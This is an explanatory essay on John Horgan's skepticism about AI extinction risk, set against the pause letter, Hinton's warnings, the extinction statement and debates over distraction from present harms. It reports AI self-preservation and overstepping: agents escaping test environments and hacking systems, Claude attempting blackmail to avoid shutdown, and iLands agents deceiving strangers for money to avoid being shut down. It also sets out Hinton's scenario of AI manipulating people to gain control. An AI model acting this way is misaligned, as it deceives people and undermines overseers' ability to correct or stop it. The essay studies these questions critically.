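# John Horgan on claims that AI could end humanity, 2023 to 2026

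## Who John Horgan is and which warnings he was answering

John Horgan is an American journalist who has covered science since the 1980s and made his name with the 1996 bestseller *The End of Science*. Since 2023 he has written about artificial intelligence on his own website. During that time, prominent computer scientists and the heads of the companies building AI have warned publicly that it might wipe out humanity. In *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It*, Horgan (2026) dismissed the threat from superintelligent robots as "sci-fi bullshit," but he feared that AI's net effects would be catastrophic because rich and powerful people would use it to become richer and more powerful.

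Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An outcome can therefore be catastrophic without being existential, and most of the outcomes Horgan fears seem to be of that kind.

Horgan studied English and then journalism at Columbia University, and he concedes to his critics that he has no scientific training. His first job, from 1983 to 1986, was at *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers. In 1986 he joined the staff of *Scientific American*, which fired him in 1997 after a dispute over his book *The End of Science*, as he recounts in *About John Horgan*. In the book he argued that pure science, by which he meant the search for basic knowledge of nature and of ourselves, might be nearly over. He thought researchers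 would keep refining and applying what they knew but would make no more discoveries as profound as natural selection or quantum mechanics. The physicist Phil Anderson coined the word "Horganism" for excessive pessimism about science, and Horgan took it as his Twitter handle.

Horgan has taught at Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey, since 2005, and by his own account he spent three years ranting about AI in class. His column, Cross-Check, ran at *Scientific American* from 2010 to 2020, and he restarted it on his own site in 2023. In *An AI-Hater Tries to Learn the Math That Underlies AI*, Horgan (2026) called AI's explosive growth "the biggest science story of my career."

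### His doubts before ChatGPT

Horgan's skepticism predates the chatbots. In *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 column for Scientific American, he mocked followers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a "cult". They expected advances in computing, neuroscience and other fields to transform human minds and bodies, a change known as the Singularity. In December 2020, he explained how he had become a doubter in *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, also for Scientific American.

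In 1984, Horgan edited an article for *IEEE Spectrum* in which Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist, forecast that machines would soon take over the work of lawyers, doctors, financial experts and other professionals. Horgan believed in AI's general promise at the time. Soon afterward, enthusiasm and funding fell in a slump known as an "AI winter." In the late 1990s, while researching a book, Horgan tracked Hayes-Roth down and asked how the predictions had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed, told Horgan he had a mean streak, and admitted that AI had fallen short. Engineers could write a program for one specialized task, such as chess, but could not easily adapt it to another.

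By 2020 AI was again attracting heavy investment, and Horgan collected signs that its results fell short of the claims. A team at Google Health had reported that its program beat humans at diagnosing breast cancer, but outside researchers objected that the team had not disclosed enough of its methods and code for anyone to check. One review found that only 15 percent of AI studies shared their code. An analyst who examined 40 AI start-ups thought many of them were much less valuable to society than the hype implied. Horgan also responded to Elon Musk, who in 2018 had called superintelligent AI the biggest existential crisis facing humanity. Horgan asked whether it was worse than nuclear weapons or "psychopathic politicians." He suspected that Musk, who had invested in AI, was promoting the technology by frightening people.

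Horgan concluded that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence," though he called that a guess and a hope. A string of failed forecasts is a good reason to distrust the next forecaster, but it can't establish that machines will never match us. His other reason was that the human mind remains as mysterious as ever. That bears more on whether engineers can copy the mind than on whether they can build something different that does the same work.

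One of the experts Horgan quoted in 2020 was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Bengio had complained that existing machines "learn in a very narrow way" and still made stupid mistakes. Within two and a half years, Bengio had signed both of the best-known public warnings about AI, while Horgan had not changed his view.

### The pause letter

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the argument over AI became public. In *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*, Horgan (2023) parodied the claims that chatbots would destroy us, so research must stop, or that they would save us, so research needed more money. He named no particular warning and devoted most of the essay to a talk by Erik Larson, a computer scientist critical of ChatGPT, but there had recently been a real call to stop research.

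The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated March 22, 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors were to check that developers followed them. The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

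The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter's request concerned a very small number of developers, not AI research in general. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", it suggested a threshold for the total computation in a training run, a measure most researchers accepted as a good proxy for a model's power.

The main reason the institute gave was that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control." It asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. The last of these fears is usually called loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI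 system that acts against their wishes. The first two are about present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or makes easier, such as misinformation, surveillance, job loss and automated killing. The institute added that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions for everyone else, a complaint that fits Horgan's own views.

The institute's staff drafted the text in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organizations. The other signers did not help write it. By the end of March they included more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors, along with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. People had also added some false names before the institute tightened its checks.

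That spring, two MIT students asked the letter's genuine signers what they believed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers at length. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get regulators' attention.

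Their worries varied just as much. Vardi said that doomsday was "not upon us" and that the pressing dangers, phishing and political polarization, were already here. Others brought up people's attachment to chatbots or the loss of white-collar jobs. Reiner feared that a few companies were becoming more powerful than the largest states. James Koppel, a software specialist, did worry most about extinction. He argued that even a 1 percent chance of AI eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build it.

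Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that this was coursework with a small sample, and that people who answer emails about a letter may differ from those who don't. Still, the people they reached were among the institute's first signers, whose names had given the letter its authority, and many of them had worries closer to Horgan's than to Koppel's.

### Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google, where he was a vice president. He was 75 and had won the Turing Award, the top prize in computing, for his work on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the strength of many connections). According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he clarified that he had left to discuss the dangers of AI, not to criticize the company.

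He gave his reasons at a conference that week, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. For most of his career Hinton had thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, but two things had changed his mind. First, large language models, the type of program behind ChatGPT, have far fewer connections than a brain, yet he estimated that they held about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Second, many identical copies of a model can run on different machines, and when one copy learns something, all the others can have it immediately, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it to someone else slowly and painfully.

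Hinton then turned to loss of control. AI systems have no built-in drives such as hunger, but he worried that someone would let them set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps toward a task. Such a system, he argued, would soon learn that gaining more control helps with almost any task. It could gain control without a body or a weapon by manipulating people into acting for it, having read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote." Hinton doubted that anyone would stop AI development, because Google and Microsoft were competing, as were the United States and China, and because AI had benefits in medicine. He had no solution, and he saw hope only in the fact that everyone faces the same danger and so has a reason to cooperate.

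In 2023 this was a forecast, and some of its steps were better supported than others. Subgoals were already partly real. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* points to experimental projects such as AutoGPT, which linked chatbots to other programs so that they could string simple tasks together. The next step, to a system that seeks control and outwits its overseers, was conjecture. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, flatly rejected the idea that machines would dominate people merely by being smarter.

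Horgan suspected that Musk's alarm was a form of advertising. That explanation fits Hinton badly, since he had just given up his post. Hinton did have money in at least one AI company, Cohere, but its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called talk of extinction unproductive and harmful to practical policy. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company forced her out, had a different complaint. As O'Brien reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (2023), she objected that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography "to worry about something farther off." This is an early version of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

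### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with other dangers to society at large, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. Signers therefore did not commit themselves to any account of how extinction would happen or how likely it was, or to any particular remedy.

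Hinton signed this time, as did Bengio and the chief executives of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that governments and industry should confront the threat to human existence while also addressing immediate problems such as misinformation. The Future of Life Institute had taken the same position in March, so both organizations had at least a formal reply to the distraction argument.

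The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its release he wrote in a short note, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over." The headlines surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

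Schneier is one of hundreds of signers, and his note isn't evidence that the others also misread the sentence. Hinton, for example, had said that month that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence." But because Schneier is on one list and Vardi is on the other, the number of names is a poor guide to how many experts expected AI to end humanity.

### Horgan's AI essays since 2023

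"By" marks the latest date on which an essay can have appeared.

- By October 13, 2023: *How AI Moguls Are Like Mobsters*; *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?*
- October 13, 2023: *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*
- By June 24, 2026: *The Singularity Cult*; *I Hate AI!*; *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*; *AI Ain't Gonna Save Higher Ed*
- June 24, 2026: *An AI-Hater Tries to Learn the Math That Underlies AI*
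- By July 18, 2026: *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*
- July 18, 2026: *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It*

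## The argument that AI's powers are overstated

Horgan's most detailed case that AI is overrated is *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*, his summary of a talk by Erik J. Larson. In October 2023 he asked Larson to speak at Stevens Institute of Technology because he wanted a "no-bullshit take on ChatGPT." Horgan himself mocks the hype in the opening lines, but almost everything after that about how ChatGPT works and where it fails comes from Larson. Horgan doesn't dispute any of it.

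Larson had founded two AI companies with support from Darpa, the Pentagon's research agency, and had worked at Cycorp, one of the first firms to try to build a machine with general common sense. He was also a comfortable choice for Horgan, who already doubted AI and had endorsed Larson's 2021 book, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, according to Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?* (2021).

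### Larson's argument from common sense

Larson's case depends on a distinction between induction, which uses the past to estimate what is probably true now, and abduction, which starts from an observation and works back to the most likely cause. For example, someone who sees a wet street might infer that it has probably been raining. But a water tanker might have dumped its load, children might have been playing with water guns, or a car might have run over a fire hydrant. To choose among these explanations, a person has to know what water is, where it comes from and how it behaves. Someone who notices a broken hydrant on the corner will drop the rain theory at once, without having to count wet streets. Larson calls this background knowledge a model of how the world works, and he equates it with common sense.

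Early in his career he assumed that any program able to converse properly would need abduction, and that engineers would have to program the general knowledge into it. In the early 2000s engineers found that they could instead feed a program masses of text from the internet and let it work out the patterns. ChatGPT came out of that inductive approach. Given the words so far, it estimates which words are likely to come next, adds to the text and repeats the process. (Horgan writes that it bases its replies on similar sequences in an "enormous database," which is a little misleading, because the finished model does not look up stored replies.)

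Larson argued from this that ChatGPT has no model of the world, only patterns in text, so it has nothing else to rely on when an answer starts to go wrong. His example was a news item about a woman who is suspended from her job and returns minutes later with a gun. ChatGPT correctly infers that the suspension led to the shooting. But it also tends to invent causal links between unrelated events, and when someone asks it to explain a ridiculous answer, it makes up the explanation too.

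Larson granted that people also make mistakes, but he objected that nobody could predict which questions would make ChatGPT produce nonsense. He called this flaw "fatal" for any crucial task. Engineers could patch individual errors, but he compared that to plugging holes in a boat that keeps springing new ones. He concluded that ChatGPT would probably not lead to superintelligence.

Larson also conceded that ChatGPT had surprised him, because it overcame language problems that he had expected, in his 2021 book, to last longer. This seems to me the most important sentence in the essay, though Horgan passes over it quickly.

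Larson had expected AI to keep failing at those tasks because he thought they required abduction. Either ChatGPT had picked up some of the necessary knowledge from text, or the tasks had never required that knowledge. In both cases, knowing that a program works by induction had already proved a poor guide to what it would be unable to do.

### How Larson's forecasts have held up

Larson's boldest forecast, that AI was heading for a dead end, looks wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. By November 2026, public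 models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

That same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

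A narrow version of Larson's claim may still be true. Nobody has publicly shown a superintelligence, and perhaps models trained only to predict text would have stopped improving. Developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and let them run code and search the web. But they made these additions to the same kind of language model that Larson thought was "not going to be a path forward," and progress has not stopped.

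His forecast about reliability has been more accurate. A time horizon of 27 hours means that a model fails about half the tasks of that length, and the average doesn't show which ones. This is very close to Larson's original complaint. The blog mathbabe makes a similar point about AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own. They are "relentless and clever," but they behave inconsistently and do things that people did not foresee, which makes them hard to audit.

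Larson argued that nobody can trust the system with crucial tasks because nobody can predict its errors, but that doesn't follow. Nobody had to trust Claude to accept the Riemann proof, because Lean would have rejected a faulty step. An unreliable system can do very important work where people can easily check it. His warning still applies where checking is slow or impossible, or where the damage happens before anyone checks.

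Larson's claim about current events was already out of date when he made it. He told his audience on October 4 that ChatGPT was "basically blind" to anything after January 2022. According to Horgan's postscript, Larson told him after the talk that Microsoft had connected ChatGPT to its search engine, Bing, in September. Larson allowed that one could therefore say ChatGPT knew about current events, "although it's basically writing summaries of webpages."

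Larson also observed that businesses had been slow to adopt ChatGPT, and he suspected that its flaws were the reason. This may have been fair in 2023, but by June 2026 nearly every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, was experimenting with AI, according to Salon (2026). Experimenting is weak evidence of adoption, but customers are also paying for AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Some of that comes from individual subscribers, so it is only a rough measure of business use, but it suggests that companies do want the product.

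### Horgan on machines and mathematicians

Horgan himself had taken a rather different view three months before Larson's talk. In *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?*, Horgan (2023) doubted some of the claims made for AI but wrote that it seemed "pretty clear that machines are already replacing human mathematicians." He compared mathematicians to bank tellers, travel agents and cashiers, and thought their own wishes were moot.

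Horgan had been interested in this question for three decades. In "The Death of Proof," a *Scientific American* article, he reported that mathematicians were relying more and more on computers, and asked whether the great mathematicians of the next century would be made of silicon. Mathematicians were annoyed, and gave the name "Horgan surface" to a shape that computer calculations strongly suggested should exist but that a rigorous proof then ruled out. Horgan later acknowledged the problem this posed for his thesis, and published responses from three experts in *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All*. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote that "the last quarter century has not been kind to your thesis," and also posted his reply on his blog as *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*.

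Aaronson had also told Horgan that computers might someday replace people in all of mathematical research, but that by then they might be able to replace science journalists too. Horgan took this as a joke, but in 2023 he wrote that after ChatGPT it seemed like prophecy.

The 2023 essay describes Lean, which later checked the Riemann proof. Horgan reports the hope that programs like it, with help from AI, would discover new mathematics. He also reports that the mathematician Michael Harris, who sees mathematics as a free, creative activity, fears such tools will encourage people to treat it as a commodity. Horgan then borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a manual to choose which Chinese characters to send out in answer to the ones that come in. He seems to understand the language but doesn't. Searle meant the man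 to stand for a computer, and Horgan suggests that mathematicians who rely on machines will come to resemble the man too.

Seventeen million lines of Lean would give Horgan a good example, since no mathematician could read and understand them all. Within days, however, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his computer checks had also confirmed a 76,000-line version. That is still very long, but it suggests that people may be able to shorten and study what a machine has found.

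Horgan's forecast about mathematics has therefore proved much more accurate than the talk he endorsed that October. The two are compatible to some extent, since a machine with little common sense might still excel at mathematics, which has exact rules and a reliable way to check answers. But a reader who took only Larson's advice in 2023 would have been badly prepared for 2026.

The essay got one sympathetic response, Mind Matters' *Science as Insight vs. Science as Power* (2023), which compared Horgan's remark that the main goal of modern science is power, not insight, to a passage by the writer C. S. Lewis. The essay's ending also concerns power. Horgan imagines mathematics as a factory where robots do the heavy lifting and the owners keep getting richer.

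Horgan published the essay on mathematics five weeks after the extinction statement, but it mentions none of that year's public warnings. Neither does the report of Larson's talk.

Horgan has continued to write about skeptics. *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (Horgan, 2026) reports on an April event at Stevens with Emily Bender, a fierce critic of AI. A librarian in the audience praised her point that language brainwashes people into accepting "artificial intelligence." By June, however, Horgan was using an argument that holds even if AI is powerful. He replied to people who cite AI's discoveries in mathematics, biology and physics that it may help a few good scientists but also helps "fools and frauds" produce nonsense faster. He reasoned that if useful results grow linearly and noise grows exponentially, the useful results eventually become undetectable.

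The arithmetic is right if the noise grows that way and nobody gets better at filtering it. Horgan calls this a hypothesis and offers no measurements. Lean is one filter, and it works equally well however many bad proofs it has to check. Most fields have nothing similar, so they have more reason to worry.

### Whether a dangerous AI has to be sentient

In the October 2023 essay, Larson is frustrated by scenarios in which machines become "sentient and nasty," like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thinks these scenarios distract from real dangers. Horgan dismissed superintelligent robots in a similar spirit in July 2026, and has held this view since his 2010 column on the Singularity. He titled a later essay *The Singularity Cult*. In an introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he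 gave two examples of smart people whose beliefs he finds preposterous: a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Yudkowsky, a theorist known for his warnings about AI.

Horgan has called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision," a phrase that IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* quotes and disputes. His reason is that nobody has cracked the neural code, the rules by which brain activity gives rise to thought, and that each mind may be irreducibly individual, which would make it extremely difficult to copy a person's mind into a computer. This is a reasonable objection to uploading minds, but it has little force against a machine that engineers build in some other way.

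The usual case for loss of control does not depend on sentience or malice either. It goes roughly like this:

1. Developers give a system a goal, or train one into it, that differs somewhat from what they want.
2. The system is good at making and carrying out plans.
3. For most goals, it helps to have more resources and to avoid being switched off.
4. A capable enough system may therefore resist people who try to correct it, unless its developers have found a way to prevent this.

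Step 3 does not require a machine to have feelings, just as a chess program needs no hatred to take its opponent's queen. Hinton's 2023 argument about subgoals is a version of this idea. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) gives another version in its skeptical summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, in which a machine pursues its own goals by manipulating people or using their bodies as raw material.

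Readers of Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter debated this step in the comments on a 2023 essay. One pointed out that a machine with the goal of making paper clips would do better to "seize the means of production" first. A reply suggested that a superintelligence might have goals that do not require maximum power. That objection is fair, because step 3 describes a tendency that nobody has shown must hold for every system. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) goes further, arguing that tales of machines with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. This argument is stronger against HAL than against the four steps above, which do not mention a will.

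There is also some evidence from practice. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. That can be considered a failure of control whether or not the agents felt anything.

None of this shows that extinction is likely. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, not what it would do with more freedom. An escape that a developer later discloses is far short of a system that nobody can stop. To cause extinction, a system would need to have badly wrong goals, hide them or overcome the people who notice, acquire the means to kill everyone, and succeed before anyone could recover.

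Idle Words describes how physicists at Los Alamos checked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They understood the physics fairly well, so they could work out how much energy colliding nitrogen atoms would release and whether the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. That is a good reason to distrust precise odds of doom, but it also means Horgan has no such calculation to support his confidence that there is no danger.

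A skeptic in late 2026 probably does best to accept that AI is powerful and question the steps from that power to human extinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubted such scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with "AI 2027," an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to share human aims, brings great prosperity, and in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the forecast, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three.

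A long story like this becomes less likely with each added step. If extinction takes five steps, each with a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total probability is about 3 percent. At 70 percent per step it is about 17 percent, a little below Alexander's lower figure. These numbers are only illustrations, and there may be several routes to extinction, which would raise the total. The exercise gives a skeptic good grounds to reject high odds, but much weaker grounds for Horgan's view that the whole subject is science fiction, since even a 3 percent chance of extinction would be an enormous risk.

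Another science writer, Philip Ball, argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the idea that its products could destroy humanity. If so, the industry's claims deserve close scrutiny, but the warning could still be true even if companies profit from it.

### Robert Wright's disagreement

Few people have published replies to Horgan by name about AI, and their replies mostly address his older claims about proofs or the Singularity. Wright, a journalist who writes about evolution and religion, makes the most interesting comparison. Both men covered AI in its early years and drew opposite lessons. Horgan edited an overconfident forecast in 1984 and became wary of hype. Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983 and, according to Fortune (2026), admits in his new book that he completely missed the significance of neural networks. He now predicts an "earthquake"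 in economics, politics, culture and family life.

In *The God Test* (2026), Wright argues that AI belongs to a process that began with the origin of life. Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026) interprets Wright as saying that AI is the climax of that process, and so a bigger event than the origin of language. Wright thinks the decisions people make now could lead to "irreversible dystopia, even catastrophe," or to a much better world. He takes seriously the fears that Horgan dismisses. According to the Publishers Weekly review, *The God Test*, he cites cases in which models deceived people or chose harm over failure, including one in which Claude attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. The reviewer found the book intriguing but unconvincing.

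Wright wants new forms of international governance and a broader moral outlook (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026, in *Scaling Laws*). He would also slow or pause AI development, according to a longtime reader's review, Finite Ape's *The God Test*.

Years before this dispute, Horgan wrote in *Does Evolution Have a "Higher Purpose"?* that he and Wright often disagreed but that he found Wright's views "immensely stimulating." He also called Wright's belief in a higher purpose to evolution "neo-geocentrism," and he might say the same of the idea that AI completes the history of life. But the argument that humans could lose control of AI doesn't depend on evolution having a purpose, so a reader can reject that belief and still share Wright's concern about models that deceive people.

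In July 2026 Horgan announced that he would discuss Wright's book *The God Test* with him in a public Zoom event on October 6. They may agree more about politics than about superintelligence. One commenter on the NonZero Newsletter credits the book with the point that accelerating social stress has often increased support for authoritarian politicians. AI could contribute to that without becoming superintelligent.

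## The argument that powerful people, not machines, are the danger

In his July 2026 essay, Horgan says he fears the companies that sell AI, which he calls "AI pushers," rather than superintelligent robots. He says they have designed AI to be addictive, and that almost everyone he knows now uses it almost all the time. According to him, the companies reward politicians who do their bidding, crush those who defy them, and pay human experts to help them replace human experts. He adds that their data centers use huge amounts of energy and warm the climate, and that some of their products "monitor, control and kill people."

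Horgan gives little evidence for these charges in July, though he had given some in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, published on May 4. There he cites New York Times reports that the Pentagon had made deals with some of the biggest technology companies to expand its AI capabilities, and that Republicans and Democrats were joining forces against data centers over electricity prices, home values and environmental damage. He also complains that companies design chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true.

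Constant use of a chatbot is weak evidence of addiction, because usefulness could keep people coming back as well as flattery. Horgan gives an example of this usefulness in July. His son Mac, who owns a tree-care business, asked ChatGPT about a broken dump truck. It suggested three possible repairs, and the first one worked.

Horgan expects AI's net effects to be catastrophic, a much stronger claim than that AI does harm. To support it he would have to weigh the harms against the benefits, and he doesn't try. The harms he lists also vary greatly in severity. Higher electricity bills are a hardship for some households. The harm that comes closest to catastrophic is probably a government that can watch everyone and kill without needing many soldiers to obey, because it might be impossible to remove.

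Horgan compares his reaction to AI with a trip he made in December 1985 to the Nevada Test Site, where scientists were about to explode a nuclear device in a tunnel. He went because he hated nuclear weapons and wanted research on them to stop. But when the scientists explained how their instruments could record data in the split second before the blast destroyed them, he wished he could watch. He wrote a 12-page report for *IEEE Spectrum* full of technical detail. In 2026, *Why Machines Learn*, Anil Ananthaswamy's book on the mathematics of AI, had a similar effect on him. He now admits that AI is "kind of cool," but he doubts that learning the math will help him oppose AI companies, since people don't need a degree in nuclear physics to know that hydrogen bombs are bad for them.

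That is fair for hydrogen bombs, because everyone agrees on what they do. But people disagree about what AI will do, partly over technical questions such as whether an AI system could evade its operators.

Horgan thinks a ban on AI is even less likely than a ban on nuclear weapons, partly because AI is useful. After the linguist Emily Bender spoke at Stevens in April, Horgan asked her what realistic hope there was of stopping or slowing AI, given that AI companies were so powerful and had allied with President Trump, who opposed regulation. Bender said that local opposition to data centers gave her hope. There is a bit more hope in nuclear history, since the United States stopped its explosive tests in 1992 but kept its weapons, which shows that a government can restrict a dangerous technology without banning it.

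### The agent that wanted $30

Horgan's next, much smaller example comes from *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (Horgan, 2026), which describes an email he received that September from "Wren," an AI agent on a platform called iLands. The email concerned his 2023 column about a *Nature* study that found science was becoming less disruptive. Wren told him that the journal had just published a critique of the study and a reply from its researchers, and offered to write him a short, verified brief on the dispute for $30.

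Horgan was impressed, especially by the emphasis on fact-checking. He asked Wren who employed it and who would get the money. Wren replied that it had no employer, that a human had "awakened" it but did not direct its work, and that the $30 would pay for the computing that kept it running. Horgan then found an article in *Futurism* about iLands agents that begged people for $20, said they would be shut down without it, and sometimes pretended to be children.

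Horgan's funny story about a nuisance doesn't fit his theory very well. He looked for the person behind the machine, and Wren told him there wasn't one. That may be false, and people certainly built iLands and chose to make its agents pay their own way. Still, a program that deceives strangers to keep itself running, without needing a tycoon to order each lie, is a small and clumsy version of what Hinton warned about in 2023.

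### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is supposed to show why it is a mistake to worry about extinction in addition to everything on Horgan's list. In his October 2023 essay, Horgan reports Erik Larson as saying that science-fiction scenarios draw attention away from the "very real dangers" of AI. Larson named misinformation, such as phony speeches and videos that could disrupt elections, and autonomous weapons, which can find and kill people without a human operator.

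Larson's second example doesn't fit the argument well. He knew of a company designing submarines that could continue a mission after a communications blackout cut them off from people. He feared that too much automation in war would mean "placing humanity's future into the hands of these systems." This fear of losing control of machines doesn't depend on superintelligence, but it is much closer to the concerns of the pause letter than to a complaint about fake videos.

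Other critics have made the distraction argument at greater length, and the published replies are to them, not to Horgan. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it from sources that include a *Nature* editorial and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
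- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies turn public debate toward future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues object that nobody has shown that talk of extinction causes these effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could explain both the funding and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, some of the money might go toward fixing present problems. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement along with the executives.

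Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter, so readers may want to check the paper's reasoning carefully. Its point about causation seems right insofar as the critics have mostly asserted the causal link. Its point about the signers is weaker, because a list of names shows who agreed with a statement but not who has political influence.

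In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments on how talk of AI catastrophe affects ordinary readers. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

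The participants then rated dangers and benefits on one or more scales: AI's capability to cause them, their likelihood within ten years, and the size of their impact. Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

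One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they were testing, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051 against 0.05). They found no such drop in the larger third experiment. The title's "do not distract" is therefore slightly stronger than the results support, but if a few headlines do distract readers, the effect is probably small or unreliable.

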